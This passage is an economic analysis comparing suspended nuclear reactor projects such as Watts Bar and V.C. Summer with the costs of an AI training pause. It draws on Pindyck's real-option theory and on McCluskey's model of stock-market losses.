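The suspension does not account for the whole cost of Watts Bar 2. Watts Bar 1, which stood idle for only five years, cost about $7 billion, and Watts Bar 2 cost about $6.4 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the reactors share some facilities, but it suggests that building a reactor at Watts Bar was expensive even without a 22-year break.

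### V.C. Summer, where nobody has decided yet

The two reactors that utilities abandoned in South Carolina in 2017 may also be completed. Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that now controls them, wants the investment firm Brookfield to finish the work. S&P Global (2025) reported that one reactor was about 48 percent complete and the other much less. Santee Cooper had sold more than $100 million of equipment but still had 80 to 90 percent of the main parts needed for both reactors. The owners gave up their federal licenses in 2019, so Brookfield and Santee Cooper will have to apply again, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project*.

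Under the agreement that Santee Cooper approved in December 2025, Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion if it committed to construction, and Santee Cooper would aim to keep a quarter of the finished plant. The cash alone is about 30 percent of the $9 billion that the original owners spent, a far better salvage value than Shoreham's. The project has this value because South Carolina needs more electricity and a reactor design from the 2010s is still worth building.

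The payment is still uncertain. Santee Cooper says Brookfield aims to decide in the first quarter of 2028, more than ten years after work stopped. Crews have been clearing the site, scanning rooms and checking old construction records, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026). Brookfield has applied for a 2031 grid connection.

Santee Cooper argues that the reactors will be quicker and cheaper to finish because it maintained the equipment. Nuclear Engineering International's *VC Summer project restart challenged* counters that reactor vessels and steam generators have sat exposed to the weather for more than eight years.

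The Nuclear Company, one of the bidders, estimated that completion would cost $20 billion to $30 billion, two to three times what the original owners had spent. It gave that figure while withdrawing its bid and complaining about the selection process, so it had little reason to understate the cost. It has since agreed to manage the project with Brookfield, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project*.

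### What an AI developer would have to rebuild

A long pause does much less damage to an unfinished AI model than to an unfinished reactor. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. The copy doesn't deteriorate, though after two years a developer might prefer to start over with better methods.

The developer could also restart with better hardware. If the price of a given amount of computing fell by 25 percent a year, a cluster that would have cost $10 billion at the start of a two-year pause would cost $5.6 billion at the end. TVA didn't have this advantage because reactors became more expensive while it waited. But the saving applies only to chips the developer hasn't bought yet, and prices might fall more slowly if the whole industry had stopped training.

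Staff are harder to keep. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treats hiring as a partly sunk cost because companies spend money finding, training and dismissing people. If one developer pauses, its rivals can hire its best researchers. If all developers pause, there are fewer model-training jobs elsewhere, but some researchers may leave the field, and those who remain will have less recent experience of running very large clusters. Developers could keep many researchers busy with safety research or with making existing models cheaper to run.

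A developer that pauses must either keep its contracts for chips and electricity, and go on paying for capacity during the pause, or get out of them and risk a long queue afterward. In an industry-wide pause the queues would probably shrink, but factories' output might shrink too, and every developer would want to order again at the same time.

Losing customers is mainly a problem for a company that pauses alone, because its customers can move to a rival's newer model and may have no reason to come back. This is probably the most expensive part of a long single-developer pause. Watts Bar is no guide to it, because TVA's customers had no other utility to switch to.

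### What waiting can be worth

The usual investment rule is to buy something if its expected benefits exceed its cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed that this rule can be wrong when the buyer can postpone the purchase but can't undo it. While waiting, the buyer may learn something that prevents a bad investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, credits the theory to several works, including a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

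Pindyck's 1990 paper gives a simple example. A company can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. With a 10 percent discount rate, the company's choices are worth:

Build now = $1,100 − $800 = $300

Wait a year, and build only if the price rises = ½ × ($1,650 − $800) ÷ 1.1 = $386

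Waiting is therefore worth an extra $86, even though building now would be profitable on average. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the first year's sales would be worth more than the chance to avoid a mistake.

A developer that doesn't know whether regulators will allow its next model faces a similar choice about ordering a cluster. But the argument applies only to money the developer hasn't spent. A company that already owned the widget factory would lose $100 by closing it for a year, and would learn next year's price either way. For the same reason, a pause can save a developer from a bad order for new chips, but it has no such benefit for chips already in its data centers.

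Competition also reduces the value of waiting. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly if a rival could take the market first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* adds that delaying preserves an option only if the company has a credible right to act later. A developer that pauses alone may lose its market, and one that pauses under a law with no end date can't be sure it will be allowed to resume.

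The source of the new information also matters. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) describes a project whose first stage costs $1. There is an even chance that this stage finishes the job and an even chance that finishing it will take another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, less than its expected cost of $3. The company should still start, because it can give up if the second stage proves necessary, which makes starting worth $0.40 on average. It would learn nothing by waiting, since only doing the work reveals the cost.

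In the paper's opposite case, a project worth $3.20 when finished costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, whatever the company does. Starting now earns $0.20, but waiting a year and building only if the cost falls earns $0.60 on average. Pindyck applied both ideas to American reactors in the 1980s, when builders faced engineering problems they could discover only by building and rule changes that would come whether or not they built.

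Both kinds of uncertainty exist in AI. A pause will help developers if they can learn whether a more capable model is safe from safety research on existing models, but it won't help much if they can find out only by training the new model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates that, in a scenario of rapid AI progress, a month's pause at the start reduces the accumulated risk by 0.117 on the paper's scale if developers divide their remaining work as usual, and by 0.255 if they move their research computing to safety.

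If developers move all the compute to inference during a pause, they learn at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile about two months earlier in the scenario than if they move it to safety research. Developers therefore learn least from the work that best covers the cost of idle chips. The figures depend on the paper's assumptions about how research reduces risk, but earning money would conflict with learning under many other assumptions too.

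### McCluskey's estimate of what investors would lose

Pindyck argues that for most companies, a substantial part of market value comes from opportunities to invest and grow rather than from the equipment they already own. A pause could therefore cut an AI company's value sharply even if every chip stayed in use.

Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated the effect in May 2026, partly out of concern for McCluskey's own AI shares. In the scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts powerful data centers for two years, slowing AI progress to a fifth of its usual pace. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, while cheaper computing encourages more inference. Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because the agency can't perfectly separate it from AI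 research, but robotics is almost unaffected. The scenario is close to an industry-wide training pause.

The economic assumptions are much bolder. Without a pause, economic growth rises to 30 percent a year by 2040, and interest rates reach 11 percent in 2029, compared with 7 percent under a pause. The growth figure is mostly McCluskey's guess at what investors would believe in 2028. Share prices respond mainly to expected growth and interest rates, with a brief overreaction as frightened investors sell and lenders demand more collateral.

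The table gives McCluskey's median results. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, and the model also counts the frontier labs as part of it.

| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Chip companies | $8 trillion | 56.2 percent | 49.5 percent |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6 percent | 34.1 percent |
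| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1 percent | 23.8 percent |
| Other S&P 500 companies | $35 trillion | 12.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| S&P 500 | $72 trillion | 27.8 percent | 17.6 percent |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion, or 25 times what the five hyperscalers are likely to invest in 2026. The frontier labs do worst. This is consistent with Pindyck's argument, since they own relatively little equipment and investors value them mostly for what they might become. The hyperscalers' other businesses help support their share prices.

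McCluskey calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary and shows what happens when they change. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others at their middle setting.

| Assumption | Settings | Fall in the S&P 500, percent | Fall in hyperscalers, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | Low, medium, high | 22.5, 27.8, 31.8 | 26.8, 34.1, 40.4 |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | Low, medium, high | 22.2, 27.8, 31.2 | 26.3, 34.1, 38.9 |
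| Yearly growth in available computing | 40 percent, 63 slowing to 40 percent, 80 percent | 24.1, 27.8, 30.8 | 29.0, 34.1, 38.4 |
| Progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75, 50, 30 percent | 24.5, 27.8, 30.3 | 29.5, 34.1, 37.7 |
| Length of the pause | 1, 2, 4 years | 27.5, 27.8, 29.6 | 33.7, 34.1, 36.7 |
| Easy AI gains still available | Low, moderate, high | 27.1, 27.8, 28.4 | 33.2, 34.1, 34.9 |

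The first two assumptions matter most. The S&P 500 falls by 18.9 percent if both are low and by 35.9 percent if both are high. McCluskey concludes that a moderately effective pause would create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it.

### Why a longer pause costs investors so little more

A four-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by only 2.1 percentage points more than a one-year pause. That is surprising, because a delay greatly reduces later revenue in the model. Without a pause, AI revenue reaches $201 trillion in 2040, more than the world economy produces today at market exchange rates. With a two-year pause, it reaches $26 trillion.

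Much of that gap comes from restrictions that continue after the pause. If growth returned to its unrestricted rate in 2030, revenue would reach about $101 trillion in 2040, roughly the level it would have reached in 2038 without a pause. But every version of McCluskey's model assumes that regulators hold AI progress to between 30 and 75 percent of the unregulated rate after the pause.

Share prices in the model depend mainly on the growth investors expect, so this lasting restriction lowers them whether the pause lasts one year or four. Extending the trend in McCluskey's three regulatory settings to a full-speed restart suggests an initial fall of about 21 percent rather than 27.8 percent. The early panic also doesn't depend much on the length of the pause, and about 10 points of the initial fall disappear within a year.

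These results are more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting share prices. The model's summary shows an implied loss of about $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, but their total value in the model before the pause is only $37 trillion. The revenue forecasts are therefore inconsistent with the share prices, since investors who believed those forecasts would presumably have paid much more for the shares.

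If the regulatory trend is roughly right, a believable promise of a full-speed restart would save investors about 7 points, over three times as much as shortening the pause from four years to one. Pindyck argued more generally in a 1990 paper that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. But governments might not want to make that promise if they were pausing because they didn't yet know whether a restart would be safe.

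### Do share prices measure the economic cost?

One correct reply to McCluskey is that the stock market is not the economy. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, adjusted for delay and risk, and it can fall by a third in a week without any data center closing. In McCluskey's results, about $7 trillion of the $20 trillion loss reverses within a year without anyone having to rebuild anything, and more than half of that recovery is at companies outside AI.

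Falling share prices can still reduce output. Suppose people spend three cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose. The $12.7 trillion loss that remains after a year would then cut annual spending by about $380 billion. Companies that planned to sell shares to pay for new projects would also raise less money. These effects are serious but much smaller than the headline loss.

Another reply, that the money would move to the next most promising investment, is only partly true for shares. Every seller needs a buyer, so the money one investor takes out of Nvidia is money another puts in. If everybody values Nvidia less, its price falls without an equal sum going into other investments.

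The reply is stronger for money that companies have not yet spent. Hyperscalers could return that money to shareholders, who might invest it in housing, factories or medicine. If $800 billion that would have earned 10 percent in data centers earned 7 percent elsewhere, the loss would be $24 billion a year. There might be no loss if the AI projects were already unsound.

Workers and equipment already bought can't switch that quickly. An electrician can move from a data center to a factory fairly soon, but a chip designer may take years to become as productive in another field. McCluskey's model includes some movement, since robotics gets easier access to resources and companies outside AI recover nearly all of their value within a year.

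### Lost wealth, lost output and transfers

Lost wealth is a fall in what people's assets are worth. Lost output is the goods and services not produced because of the pause. A transfer moves income from one group to another. The same event often involves all three, and adding them together would count some losses twice. If a pause cuts a developer's future profits by $10 billion and its shares therefore lose $10 billion, its owners have lost $10 billion, not $20 billion.

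When a reactor is cancelled, the lost output can be worth far less than the money spent on the reactor. In South Carolina, Santee Cooper and Dominion Energy are replacing much of the capacity of two unfinished reactors with a gas plant, which regulators approved in 2026 at a cost of about $5 billion, according to Howland (2026), in *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project*. Industrial Info Resources' *South Carolina Regulators Give Green Light to 2,180-MW Gas-Fired Power Plant* puts the plant's capacity at 2,180 megawatts, almost equal to the reactors' 2,234 megawatts.

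One of those reactors, running as reliably as Watts Bar 1, would produce about 9.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the wholesale price TVA quoted for 2011, that electricity would be worth about $620 million. If other plants could produce it for 2.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the reactor's running cost, customers would still have all the electricity they wanted, and society would lose about $230 million a year, apart from any extra pollution.

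When a single developer pauses, rivals can pick up much of the revenue it loses. Suppose the developer loses $10 billion of sales over a year because its models fall behind, and rivals gain $8 billion of them. The $8 billion is a transfer between companies, and only the remaining $2 billion is lost output. The developer's shareholders may still lose a great deal, while its rivals' shareholders gain.

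During an industry-wide training pause, no rival has a better model to sell, so customers can't buy the improvements the next generation would have brought. A compute shutdown also takes away existing services.

| Type of pause | Lost wealth | Lost output | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer training pause | Mostly the developer's shareholders | Small if rivals' models are good substitutes | Large, as customers and staff move to rivals |
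| Industry-wide training pause | Shareholders across AI and chip companies | The benefits of delayed models | From chip owners to customers, through cheaper inference |
| Compute shutdown | Those shareholders, plus owners of companies that depend on AI | Existing AI services and delayed improvements | Mostly to companies and workers that can do the same jobs without AI |

McCluskey's percentages apply only to the middle row. A single developer might even gain from a short pause if investors value its caution, as they may have when Anthropic delayed its training in November. A compute shutdown would probably do more damage than McCluskey estimates, because McCluskey assumes that inference continues and even grows.

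The output lost in an industry-wide pause is very hard to estimate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. In a $30 trillion economy, losing a year of that contribution would reduce output by $30 billion to $9 trillion. McCluskey's growth assumption is near the top of the range. A training pause would delay only part of the gain, because companies would keep finding new uses for existing models.

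The size of that part is unclear. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, had not seen a great analysis of the benefits lost per unit of time. The post suggests imagining a world in which anyone can use and adapt the best current models, but each year can spend only a small share of the original training compute on changing them. The benefit lost to the pause would be the difference between what people achieved in that world and what they would have achieved with newer models.

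The immediate losses from a compute shutdown are easier to estimate because customers already pay for the services. Anthropic alone was earning about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers presumably valued the service at more than they paid, so a year without it would cost society at least that much, minus the savings on electricity and other running costs and the value customers could get from the next best alternative.
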